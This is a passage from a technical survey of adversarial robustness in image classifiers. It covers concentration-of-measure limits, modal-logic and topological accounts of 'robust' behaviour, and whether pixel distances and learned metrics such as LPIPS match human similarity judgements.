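Researchers have also tried to prove that the unavoidable error is large by using concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, if a set contains a sizeable share of the inputs, almost all inputs are close to it.

The standard example is the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over it and distances measured along the surface. Take n = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The height of a random point above or below the equator is typically about 1/√n, or 0.018. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, and a hemisphere enlarged by a tenth covers almost the whole sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest surroundings, states that no other set covering at least half the sphere grows more slowly. As Shafahi, Huang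 and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, explain, the share of the sphere farther than b from any such set is at most

α(b) = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)b²/2).

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use such bounds to show that even a small set of errors can leave nearly every input close to an error. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. For n = 3,072, α(b) falls below 1% at b = 0.052. Let S be the set of inputs farther than 0.052 from every error. If S covered half the sphere or more, over 99% of the sphere would lie within 0.052 of S. That region would include some errors, which contradicts the definition of S. So more than half of all inputs lie within 0.052 of an error. Applying the inequality again to this set shows that at least 99% of inputs lie within 0.104 of an error. For comparison, two random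 points on the sphere are about 1.57 apart.

The argument works for many other spaces, with different numbers. If a picture consists of 784 independent pixels and a classifier errs on 1% of such pictures, then 99% of them can be turned into misclassified pictures by changing at most 85 pixels. The proof allows each pixel to have any distribution, but it requires the pixels to be independent, and neighbouring pixels in real pictures are far from independent.

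As Dohmatob points out, these results depend on the classifier making ordinary errors, so they don't apply to a perfect classifier. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues does. If the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, and the inputs of that class are nowhere more than V times as dense as an even spread, then at most a share V · α(ε) of them are both correctly classified and more than ε from a different label. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, α(ε) is about 0.00000013, so even if V is a million, at most 13% of the inputs meet both conditions.

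This holds for every classifier, including the oracle. If the true classes divided such a sphere, most inputs would lie close to a true boundary, so a small change would alter the correct label as well. Shafahi and colleagues do not require an adversarial example to keep its true label, so their theorem does not imply that a classifier must err where a person would not.

Fawzi and colleagues study the same question with a more realistic model of pictures. They assume that a function g with Lipschitz constant L turns d independent normally distributed numbers into a picture, much as image generators do. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, then for at least 83% of them, some change of size 2L gives another picture that g can produce but with a different label. If g is scaled so that L = 1 and a typical picture has length √d, this change is 2% of that length for d = 10,000 but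 20% for d = 100, which is not small. Since the result also applies to human vision, Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with many independent inputs can describe natural images.

The choice of distance also matters. Real images occupy part of a cube, with each value between 0 and 1, and the concentration bounds for ℓ∞ changes in this cube are weak. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match the bounds, so better proofs could not strengthen them much. A classifier that checks only whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 divides the cube in half. If images are spread evenly over the cube, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can change the label of only 6.3% of them, however many pixels there are.

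Higher resolution does not in itself make robustness harder to achieve either. Shafahi and colleagues consider replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of b × b identical pixels. Every ℓ2 distance between digits grows by a factor of b, and they prove that the attack size needed to defeat every classifier grows by the same factor. In their experiments, digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also much easier to protect than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values. They attribute this to each class of enlarged digits being packed into a much smaller region, because neighbouring pixels are almost copies of one another.

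The robustness of their digit networks collapsed once the attack passed a certain size, as the concentration bounds predict. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes a similar drop in another experiment on digits. Well-separated classes would produce the same pattern, though, because attacks on them start to succeed only when their size reaches half the gap between the classes.

### Data that occupy small regions

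Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reply that real data are far from evenly spread. They prove that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region. Suppose each class has a region that contains all but a share δ of it, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under ℓ2 attacks of size ε. When δ = γ = 0, the classes are more than 2ε apart, and this case is the nearest-class construction again.

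Their example on the sphere shows how the concentration bounds can fail to constrain such data. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point p, with its distance from p spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier draws its boundary at distance 0.1 from p. An attack of size 0.01 succeeds against the tenth of the first class closest to the boundary and, in high dimensions, against almost none of the second. If the classes are equally common, the total error is about 5%, whatever the dimension. The density of the first class is unbounded near p, so V is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous.

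Shafahi and colleagues anticipated this loophole and suggest adding a little random noise to each picture, which gives even an infinitely thin set of data a positive volume and a finite density. But V can still be very large. On the sphere with n = 3,072, the points within 0.5 of a given point make up less than 10⁻⁹⁸⁰ of the surface, so V exceeds 10⁹⁸⁰ for a class confined to that area.

Pal and colleagues also prove a converse, that a robust classifier can exist only if some class lies mostly in a tiny volume. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that no attack leads out of it. Within the region assigned a given label, the inputs farther than ε from every input with a different label make up at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, where n is the number of dimensions. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds how much a set grows when it is thickened. For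 n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the bound is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

Pal and colleagues infer that natural images may be concentrated in this sense. The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its assumptions already imply nearly the same conclusion. If no attack of size 0.1 can lead out of the ball, all the data lie within 0.9 of its centre, and that smaller ball also has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the full ball's volume. In high dimensions, a set can have a negligible volume and still extend almost everywhere. The distance between the classes' regions, which the first theorem uses, is a much better guide to robustness than their volume.

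Other researchers have tried to measure the limits of real datasets directly. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) look for a set containing a given share of the pictures, with as few others as possible within ε of it. If a set with 5% of the pictures has only 15% within ε of it, concentration alone cannot rule out a classifier with 5% ordinary error and 85% accuracy under attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches among sets on one side of a flat boundary. Such sets need not resemble a real classifier's mistakes, which tend to occur on pictures with uncertain labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore considers only sets of such pictures, which gives a stricter limit.

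*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric argument to convolutional networks with random weights. A result about random weights does not settle what training can achieve.

The certified network LipNeXt, described earlier, correctly labels 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. It was not trained on these photographs, so the figure estimates its performance on new ones from the same source. The unavoidable error for such photographs at that radius is therefore at most about 18%, even if the geometry of high-dimensional spaces might lead one to expect more.

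## Robustness as an operator in modal logic

The results so far depend on a particular distance or set of inputs. A more general approach is to write down rules that any notion of "robustly" should obey and derive what follows from them. Modal logic provides the tools for this, since it studies expressions such as "necessarily" and "it is known that", which, like "robustly", turn one statement into another.

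Let φ be a behaviour that a classifier can show on an input, such as giving it the label "3". Hornischer writes □φ for "the classifier robustly shows φ". The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". The formula ◇φ abbreviates ¬□¬φ, which means that φ is not robustly absent.

### Two readings of "robustly"

- Fixed radius: □φ is true at x if φ holds at every allowed input less than ε from x.
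- Open set: □φ is true at x if φ holds throughout some open set that contains x.

The first reading gives fixed-radius robustness, and the second gives variable-radius robustness. McKinsey and Tarski worked out the second in 1944. On their reading, the inputs where □φ is true form the interior of φ's region, which is the largest open set inside it. The inputs where ◇φ is true form the closure, which is the region together with its boundary.

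The two readings share some laws and differ on others.

| Law | In words | Fixed radius | Open set |
|---|---|---|---|
| □φ → φ | What holds robustly holds | Always | Always |
| □(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ (□φ ∧ □ψ) | Two behaviours are robust together exactly when each is robust | Always | Always |
| □φ → □□φ | What is robust is robustly robust | Can fail | Always |
| φ → □◇φ | If φ holds at x, then φ is within reach of every input similar to x | Always | Can fail |

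The third law can fail for a fixed radius. Suppose three pictures have shapes 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, ε is 0.15, and a classifier labels the first two "3" and the last "5". Only the first two pictures are within 0.15 of the first, so the first is robustly a "3". But the "5" is within 0.15 of the second picture, so the second is not robustly a "3", and the first is therefore not robustly robustly a "3". This cannot happen on the open-set reading, because if φ holds throughout an open set U around x, then U is an open set around each of its points, so φ is robust throughout U.

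The fourth law holds for a fixed radius because distance is symmetric, so x is within ε of x' whenever x' is within ε of x. The law can fail on the open-set reading. Suppose the space is the whole segment of shapes and φ holds only at s = 0.5. Then ◇φ is also true only at 0.5, and □◇φ is true nowhere because a single point of the segment contains no non-empty open set.

The law for "and" holds for any finite number of behaviours. Van Benthem and Bezhanishvili point out in *Modal Logics of Space* that it extends to infinitely many on the fixed-radius reading but not on the open-set reading, because the intersection of infinitely many open sets need not be open.

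The first three laws, together with the rule that whatever holds everywhere holds robustly, make up a system called S4. McKinsey and Tarski proved that S4 is complete for lists of real numbers of any fixed length, meaning that every formula true for all choices of regions follows from these laws. Therefore, no formula of this language distinguishes a line from the 784-dimensional space of digit pictures.

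As van Benthem and Bezhanishvili note, the language also cannot express connectedness unless one adds an operator for "everywhere". With that operator, one can state that if φ is either robustly present or robustly absent at every input, then φ is present everywhere or nowhere. This statement holds exactly when the space is connected. For a connected space, it is the earlier result that only one label can occur if every label must have a positive robust radius.

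### Four principles about trust

Hornischer's main theorem covers both readings and many others, because it leaves open what counts as "relevantly similar". Behaviours occur in states, which include the input and may also include the network's weights or training data. Two similar states could be prompts with the same meaning for a language model, or applicants who differ only in gender for a program that decides on loans.

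Let T be the set of behaviours for which people can trust the system. Hornischer does not define T and assumes only four principles, in which Eφ means that φ holds in at least one state:

- Factivity: □φ → φ. What the system does robustly, it does.
- Robustness: φ → □φ for every φ in T. Whenever the system shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- Countermodels: ¬φ → E□¬φ for every φ in T. If a trustworthy behaviour is ever absent, then it is robustly absent somewhere.
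- Moore-closure: for every φ in T, some behaviour in T is equivalent to φ ∨ □¬φ. If people can trust the system about φ, they can also trust that nobody can trick it into φ by a small change.

The robustness principle has a counterpart in the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been wrong, which they call the safety condition. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, but would have had a false one if they had read it a minute earlier. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, applies this condition to networks and argues that one should trust a network only if one is in a position to know that its outputs are correct. One example is a network that detected Covid in chest X-rays partly from the space above the patient's shoulders. Even when its diagnosis was correct,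 it could easily have been wrong if the patient had sat differently.

Hornischer motivates the countermodels principle with the label "7". A classifier might not assign this label to a picture on the border between a 1 and a 7, though a slight change to the picture would make it do so. But there should also be pictures, such as a clear 2 or an entirely black image, that it robustly does not label a 7.

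Moore-closure is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore's sentence "p, but I do not know it", which can be true of a person but cannot be known by that person to be true. The formula φ ∨ □¬φ is the negation of that sentence, with ¬φ in place of p and "robustly" in place of "I know". It is true in a state if the system shows φ there or if it does not show φ in any similar state.

### Why the principles leave only trivial behaviour

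Suppose that some trustworthy φ is absent in a state, but not robustly absent. The principles then lead to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Let ψ be φ ∨ □¬φ. It is false in the given state, and by Moore-closure it belongs to T (up to equivalence).
2. By Countermodels, ψ is robustly absent in some state t, so □(¬φ ∧ ¬□¬φ) is true there.
3. By the law for "and", both □¬φ and □¬□¬φ are true at t.
4. By Factivity, the second of these gives ¬□¬φ, which contradicts the first.

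So whenever a trustworthy behaviour φ is absent, it is robustly absent, and by the robustness principle it is robustly present whenever it is present. Therefore no state with φ is similar to a state without it, so φ has no decision boundary.

The first half of this argument is called Fitch's lemma. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963 with "known" in place of "robustly" and "possibly" in place of "in some state". Suppose every truth could be known, and p is a truth that nobody knows. Then someone could know that "p is true and nobody knows it". But if someone knew that p is true, it would be false that nobody knows it. So if all truths can be known, all truths are already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), an anonymous referee supplied the proof in 1945, and scholars identified the referee sixty years later as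 Alonzo Church.

For a fixed radius, the result adds little to the argument from ε-chains. If φ is present at x' and absent at x, less than ε away, the robustness principle already requires φ at x. This follows from symmetry, without the other three principles. The theorem adds more where similarity holds in only one direction. Hornischer mentions programs that change the population they judge, as when loan applicants adapt to a program's decisions. The later population may count as similar to the earlier one even though the change cannot be undone.

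### Three notions of robustness

Hornischer tests three notions against the principles. For the first two, he lets T contain every behaviour that is robust wherever it occurs.

Robustness with a fixed radius satisfies all four principles, so every trustworthy behaviour is trivial. Because many tasks have no gap between the classes, Hornischer concludes that this notion of robustness is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

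A variable radius satisfies Factivity and Robustness. It also satisfies Moore-closure, because whatever is robust is robustly robust, so wherever φ ∨ □¬φ is true, it is robustly true. Since non-trivial behaviour is possible here, Countermodels has to fail. Suppose a classifier answers "3" for s < 0.5 and "5" otherwise, and let φ be the answer "3". Then φ ∨ □¬φ is false only at s = 0.5, and it is robustly false nowhere. Hornischer finds this notion too weak, because with the usual topology on pixels even a badly trained stop-sign detector satisfies it.

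The third notion gives each state a probability distribution over states, usually one that makes similar states more likely. The behaviour φ is robust in a state if a random draw from that state's distribution shows φ with probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.7. Hornischer also applies this to language models, where a prompt and an answer together form a state. For example, when a model is asked for a fact about Paris and its answer names the city, this behaviour is robust if most answers it could generate to the same prompt also name the city.

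Factivity fails here. An unusual answer that does not name Paris still belongs to a prompt whose answers mostly do, so the model "robustly" names Paris in a state where it does not name it. The proof, however, needs only two weaker laws for the behaviours in T, □φ → ◇φ and □◇φ → ◇φ. If these and the other three principles hold, no state gives a trustworthy behaviour a probability from 1 − τ to τ. (Fitch's paradox is similarly resilient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions that replace knowledge with rational belief, which can be false.)

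Hornischer uses an example with two states, a and b, and τ = 2/3 to show that the probabilistic notion can avoid triviality. The behaviour φ occurs only in a. A draw from a's distribution gives a with probability 3/4, and a draw from b's gives a with probability 1/2. So φ is robust in a, while in b neither φ nor its absence is robust. The weaker laws hold, as do Robustness and Moore-closure, but Countermodels fails because φ is not robustly absent in either state.

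Hornischer regards this notion as a promising start. It tolerates a few exceptions among similar inputs, so it doesn't force a single label on a whole cluster. It also doesn't make every continuous classifier robust, because for an input near a boundary, considerable probability falls on the other side.

This approach has three difficulties. The first is that two behaviours can each be robust without being robust together. Suppose each of three states assigns probability 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of the others, with τ = 2/3. In the first state, a behaviour found in the first and second states has probability 3/4, as does a behaviour found in the first and third, so both are robust there. Their combination occurs only in the first state and has probability 1/2, which is below τ. Hornischer compares this to the lottery paradox, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one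 of them must win.

A second difficulty is that the weaker laws can fail for random noise. Hornischer proves that they hold if τ is at least 1/2 and every state gives itself a probability of at least 1 − τ. Random noise on photographs falls far short of the second condition, since it almost never returns exactly the same photograph, and the law □◇φ → ◇φ can then fail. For example, take lists of 3,072 numbers, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to each number, and let φ mean that the list is more than 20 from the origin in ℓ2. The noise has a length of about 13.9 and is nearly at right angles to any given list. A list at distance 10 therefore moves to about √(100 + 192) = 17.1, so φ is robustly absent there and ◇φ is false. But a second round of noise moves a list from 17.1 to about 22. ◇φ is therefore true at nearly every list reached in the first round, which makes □◇φ true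 at the original list. The no-go theorem does not cover noise of this kind without further argument.

The most serious difficulty with the probabilistic notion is that adversarial examples are rare among random changes. After random changes of 10 levels per pixel value, the 200-layer network that Wang and colleagues tested mislabelled only 7.1% of ImageNet pictures. At most 24% of the pictures can therefore have had an error probability of 0.3 or more, and at least 76% were robustly correct on the probabilistic notion with τ = 0.7. Under an attack of the same size, the network labelled only 38.5% correctly, so the attack succeeded on more than a third of the pictures even though they counted as robust. The probabilistic notion may suit accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, but it doesn't describe safety from an attacker unless the distribution gives high probability to the changes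 an attacker would choose.

### Is the countermodels principle worth keeping?

Countermodels is the principle that both non-trivial notions of robustness violate in Hornischer's examples. It is reasonable for an ordinary label. In the variable-radius example, it even holds for the answer "3", which is robustly absent at s = 0.7.

The trouble comes from applying Countermodels to φ ∨ □¬φ. This behaviour is robustly absent only if φ is absent at an input and at everything similar to it, yet present at something similar to it. Steps 3 and 4 of the proof show that this is impossible for any classifier and any measure of similarity, as long as Factivity and the law for "and" hold. Countermodels therefore requires that φ ∨ □¬φ is never absent, which means that φ has no boundary. That is already most of the theorem's conclusion. A better version of Countermodels would apply only to the labels a system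 outputs.

Philosophers have tried the same kind of repair on Fitch's paradox. Neil Tennant proposed that only "Cartesian" truths are knowable, roughly those that someone could know without contradiction. Timothy Williamson objected that this reduces the thesis to the uninteresting claim that knowable truths can be known, and Nunley's *A Critique of Cartesian Knowability* defends his objection. Kvanvig's *Restriction Strategies for Knowability* rejects the whole strategy of restricting the thesis. These objections are strong against a theory on which all truth depends on what people can know, because such a theory cannot easily exempt the truths that produce the paradox. Countermodels only checks that a trusted label has clear negative cases, which gives no reason to want clear cases of being on a boundary.

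The restricted principle is easy to satisfy, though. The badly trained stop-sign detector satisfies it if even one picture gets a probability below 0.9, because by continuity all sufficiently close pictures do too. The principle is still useful as a sanity check, but it does little to separate good classifiers from bad ones.

One can also keep Countermodels in full and drop Moore-closure. Hornischer notes that this happens on the open-set reading if T contains only behaviours whose region is the interior of its own closure. The region s < 0.5 qualifies, but the region of φ ∨ □¬φ, which is everything except s = 0.5, does not, because the interior of its closure is the whole segment. The classifier stays the same, and the only change is that "nobody can trick it into answering 3" no longer counts as a trustworthy behaviour.

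Hornischer leaves open whether a different underlying logic would help. Intuitionistic logic does not allow the step from "not not p" to p, so Fitch's argument shows only that no truth is unknown, which in that logic is weaker than "every truth is known". Intuitionistic logic is hard to justify for stored pictures, though, because there are finitely many of them and one could in principle check every similar picture to settle whether a label is robust.

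### Building the topology from clear cases

Pichler and Tagliaferri keep the open-set reading but replace the topology. They follow Hornischer's suggestion to use human judgments of similarity, and derive their open sets from cases that a person marks as clear.

Their language has symbols for basic properties such as "is an 8", the usual "not" and "and", and the operator "robustly", for which they write ℛ. They add a conditional, φ ⇛ ψ, read as "φ robustly implies ψ". It is true if

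∅ ≠ int(φ) ⊆ ψ,

where int(φ) is the interior of φ's region. So there must be at least one robust case of φ, and every robust case of φ must have the property ψ. Borderline cases of φ may lack it. For instance, every clear 8 contains two closed circles, but a carelessly written 8 may have one circle that does not quite close.

If the conditional did not require a robust case, a property with no robust cases would robustly imply everything. The requirement also means that the conditional can hold for φ but fail for a more specific version of φ, if that version has no robust cases. Nor is φ ⇛ φ a general law, since it is true exactly when φ is robust somewhere. Hornischer's Countermodels can therefore be written as ¬φ → (¬φ ⇛ ¬φ).

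The conditional adds no expressive power, because one can define it from "robustly" and "everywhere". Conversely, "φ holds everywhere" means that a tautology robustly implies φ. The conditional is useful because it shortens a common pattern of reasoning. One of its axioms is that if φ robustly implies ψ, then φ also robustly implies ℛψ. This holds because int(φ) is an open set inside the region where ψ holds, so ψ is robust throughout int(φ).

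To build the topology, a modeller first labels some training examples of a property p as robust and others as standard. A classifier trained on both kinds of label learns a region for p and a smaller core r(p) inside it. The modeller then declares every core open and adds only the sets that the definition of a topology requires. This gives the smallest topology in which the cores are open. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that it is also the strictest, meaning that any combination of basic properties that is robust at an input in this topology is also robust there in every other topology that contains the cores. At the other extreme, declaring every set open would make every property robust wherever it holds.

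The paper's example has eight images of handwritten digits, five 8s and three 7s. The modeller marks images 1, 2 and 3 as clear 8s and marks nothing else. The only open sets are then the empty set, {1, 2, 3} and the set of all eight images.

| Property | Images that have it | Images where it is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Is an 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Is a 7 | 6, 7, 8 | None |
| Has two clear circles | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
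| Has a straight line | 1, 2, 6, 8 | None |

Being an 8 robustly implies having two clear circles, even though images 4 and 5 are 8s without them. The circles turn out to be robust, although nobody marked them. Being an 8 does not robustly imply having a straight line, because image 3 has none. Being a 7 does not robustly imply anything, because no 7 is robust. Being an 8 with a straight line does not robustly imply having two clear circles, because the set {1, 2} contains no non-empty open set.

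The results in this example also depend heavily on which images the modeller marks as clear. Pichler and Tagliaferri interpret the lack of robust 7s as a sign that slight changes could alter the label of any 7, but the model would be the same if the 7s were perfectly stable and the modeller had not marked them. No image is even robustly "not an 8", so Countermodels fails for an ordinary label. Marking image 6 as a clear 7 would fix this, because {6} would then be an open set with no 8s.

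No pseudometric produces this topology, and the same was true of Kamberov's topology for the lights. This is because every open set that contains image 4 also contains image 1, but the open set {1, 2, 3} contains image 1 and not image 4. The model therefore has no robust radius, and a classification in it is either robust or not. Pichler and Tagliaferri plan to add a measure of how robust a classification is.

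Their axioms are complete for the class of all topological spaces, meaning that every formula true in all of them can be derived. The paper leaves Euclidean spaces with the usual topology to future work. The axioms cannot be enough for those spaces. The language can express "everywhere", so it can state the law about connectedness given above. That law is true in Euclidean spaces but false in a space of two separate points, so it does not follow from axioms that hold in every space.

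More seriously, a label can count as robust under this construction without being tested. The core r(p) only has to lie inside the region that the classifier labels p. Suppose a tiny change to a clear 8 makes the classifier label it 7. The altered picture then lies outside the region for 8 and so outside the core, while the original stays in the core and still counts as robustly an 8. Detecting this failure would require a core fixed independently of the classifier, for instance as all pictures that people cannot tell from a clear 8, and a test of whether the classifier labels that whole core correctly. Pichler and Tagliaferri report no experiment, so it is not known whether a classifier trained on the extra labels would learn cores that survive small changes.

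## Do the distances in use match human judgement?

Most robustness results for images use ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance on pixels as a substitute for human judgement of similarity. These distances can be large between two pictures that people find alike, so a guarantee within a small ball can miss changes that nobody would notice. If two pictures that people label differently are close together, a classifier that is robust at that distance must mislabel one of them.

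### A shifted 1 and an edited 3

If a white bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall represents the digit 1 on a black background, a person still sees the same 1 after the bar moves one pixel to the right. But the move turns the 20 pixels along the bar's left edge black and 20 new ones on the right white, so the ℓ0 distance between the two images is 40, the ℓ2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

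*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change. The ℓ2 distance between the two images is at most √20 ≈ 4.5. Under both ℓ0 and ℓ2, the 3 is closer to the 5 than a handwritten 1 is to a shifted copy of itself, so any threshold that counts the shift as small also counts the change from 3 to 5 as small.

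Moving a photograph slightly can produce a large ℓ2 distance even though the picture looks much the same to a person. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two examples from earlier work, a dog and a horse that had each been shifted and turned slightly. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the ℓ2 distance from the original was at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4. A network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. The distance d_G, which uses the best match over a group of transformations, can remove the excess distance caused by shifts, but it only accounts for transformations included in the group.

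Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest handwritten digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. One pair, a 7 and a 9, was only 3.21 apart in ℓ2. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel of a digit by 0.3 leaves it readable but moves it 8.4 in ℓ2. In ℓ∞ the noise is the smaller change, as a person would judge, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 between the 7 and the 9. Goodfellow counts this in favour of ℓ∞. However, the comparison only involves digits already in the dataset, and someone who sets out to change a digit's class can do it with a much smaller change.

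### Studies with people

Sharif and colleagues tested the second kind of error on 399 people, each of whom chose labels for 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but to mislead both. Using separate groups matters because someone who has seen the original might recognise the altered version from memory.

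For ℓ0, one team member edited digits by hand while watching the network's response, and changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, a program searched for suitable changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Distance and pictures | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
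| ℓ0, digits | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. People rated their certainty in their wrong answers at 4.19 out of 5, so they probably saw a different digit. On the photographs, certainty fell to about 3, which suggests that many pictures had become hard to recognise without looking like something else.

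The changes to the photographs were also large. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is more than 40 times 36/255, the radius at which researchers usually certify CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.1 in ℓ∞ is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds. Their results show that ℓp distances as small as those they tested do not guarantee similarity, but they do not establish this for every distance in use.

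One possible replacement is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The SSIM was only 0.36 for the slightly moved horse, but 0.95 for two portraits that differed by a swapped face and 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of it.

Combining two distances does not automatically help either. A rule that requires a picture to be close under both still excludes the shifted 1 if it is far away under one of them, while a rule that requires closeness under only one still admits the edited 3 if it is close under either.

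### Robust to changes that matter

Tramèr and colleagues studied how the second error affects robust classifiers. They call x' an invariance adversarial example for a correctly labelled input x if x' lies within ε of x and the oracle gives the two inputs different labels, but the classifier gives them the same label. In the adversarial examples discussed so far, the classifier's label changes while the true label stays fixed.

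To find such pictures, they took a digit and found the closest training picture in another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then moved the digit towards that picture as far as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand for each of ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Allowed change | Successful, found by program | Successful, made by hand |
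|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 pixels in successful cases) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network is proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made pictures with changes of this size, it gave the original digit's label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 handmade ones, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of this size alters the true label. The measured gap of 0.737 between digits of different classes does not justify that assumption, because the altered digits are not in the collection where the gap was measured.

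More robust networks agreed with people less often. Among the program-made pictures at 0.4 that had changed class for people, an undefended network agreed with the new label on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a model designed for robustness, agreed on 8%. Across a series of networks trained with different ℓ∞ limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Adding small shifts and rotations to the training attacks improved agreement, though networks trained against large changes still agreed less often than the undefended one.

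Such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits because the collection is so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class model. One feature, x₁, equals +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, equals +1 or −1 and generally has little to do with the label, but in the cleaned-up data its sign almost always matches the label. A classifier that reads only x₂ is accurate on this data and withstands changes of up to 0.99. But a change of just over ½ can flip the sign of x₁, and so the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. Ilyas and colleagues found features that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse, whereas the misleading feature here is too hard to reverse.

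### What the trade-off proves

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. Suppose there is also an input x₁ that has the same true label as x but lies farther away than ε*(x), as a shifted copy of a digit might. A classifier can be robust at x with a radius ε of two kinds:

- If ε is at most ε*(x), the guarantee does not reach x₁, so the classifier may mislabel it.
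- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the guarantee includes an input with a different true label, which the classifier has to mislabel.

No choice of ε lets a requirement based on a ball of fixed size rule out both errors, but a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would make neither.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned with the oracle" if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance and one labelled example per class, a classifier could label every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

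But alignment is too strict a requirement for a good distance. In the square of shapes and backgrounds, even the person's own distance |s − s'| is not aligned, because the shape 0.49 is a 3 but lies 0.02 from the 5 at 0.51 and 0.39 from the clear 3 at 0.1. The partition into true classes gives an aligned pseudometric, but any distance that changes gradually from one class to the next will fail the test near the border. The serious fault of ℓ0 and ℓ2 on digits is that they can place a clear 3 very close to a clear 5.

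The evidence of too much robustness is thinner for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print, and other work that used changes of 32/255 to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. These changes are two and four times the usual limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because no network was robust to large changes on photographs.

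### Distances fitted to people's choices

A better distance could use the features of a trained network. The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced. It runs two pictures x and y through an image network and records the outputs of several layers. At each position in each layer, it rescales the list of features to length 1. In the form that *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives, the distance is then

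D(x, y) = Σ over layers l of (1/(HₗWₗ)) Σ over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (F̂ₗ(x) − F̂ₗ(y))‖².

F̂ₗ is the rescaled list at one position, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer, and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own weight in wₗ. To provide training data for the weights, a person sees a reference patch and two distorted versions of it and picks the version closer to the reference. Training then adjusts the weights so that D is smaller for the version the person picked. Network features matched people's choices much better than older measures such as SSIM, whether the networks were trained with or without labels.

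D squares the differences, so it is not a pseudometric, but its square root is. Taking the root doesn't change which of two pictures is closer, so the square root matches human judgement as well as D does.

LPIPS learned from small distortions of image patches. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed the *DreamSim* distance to also reflect pose, perspective, colour and the number of objects. For their dataset, NIGHTS, they generated sets of three pictures that differ in these ways and asked people which of two was more like the reference. DreamSim joins the features of three large networks and compares the results using 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. This also needs a square root to become a pseudometric. DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of the NIGHTS test cases, but these judgements were chosen to be nearly automatic and shared by all observers, so the figure doesn't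 measure how well the distance does where people disagree.

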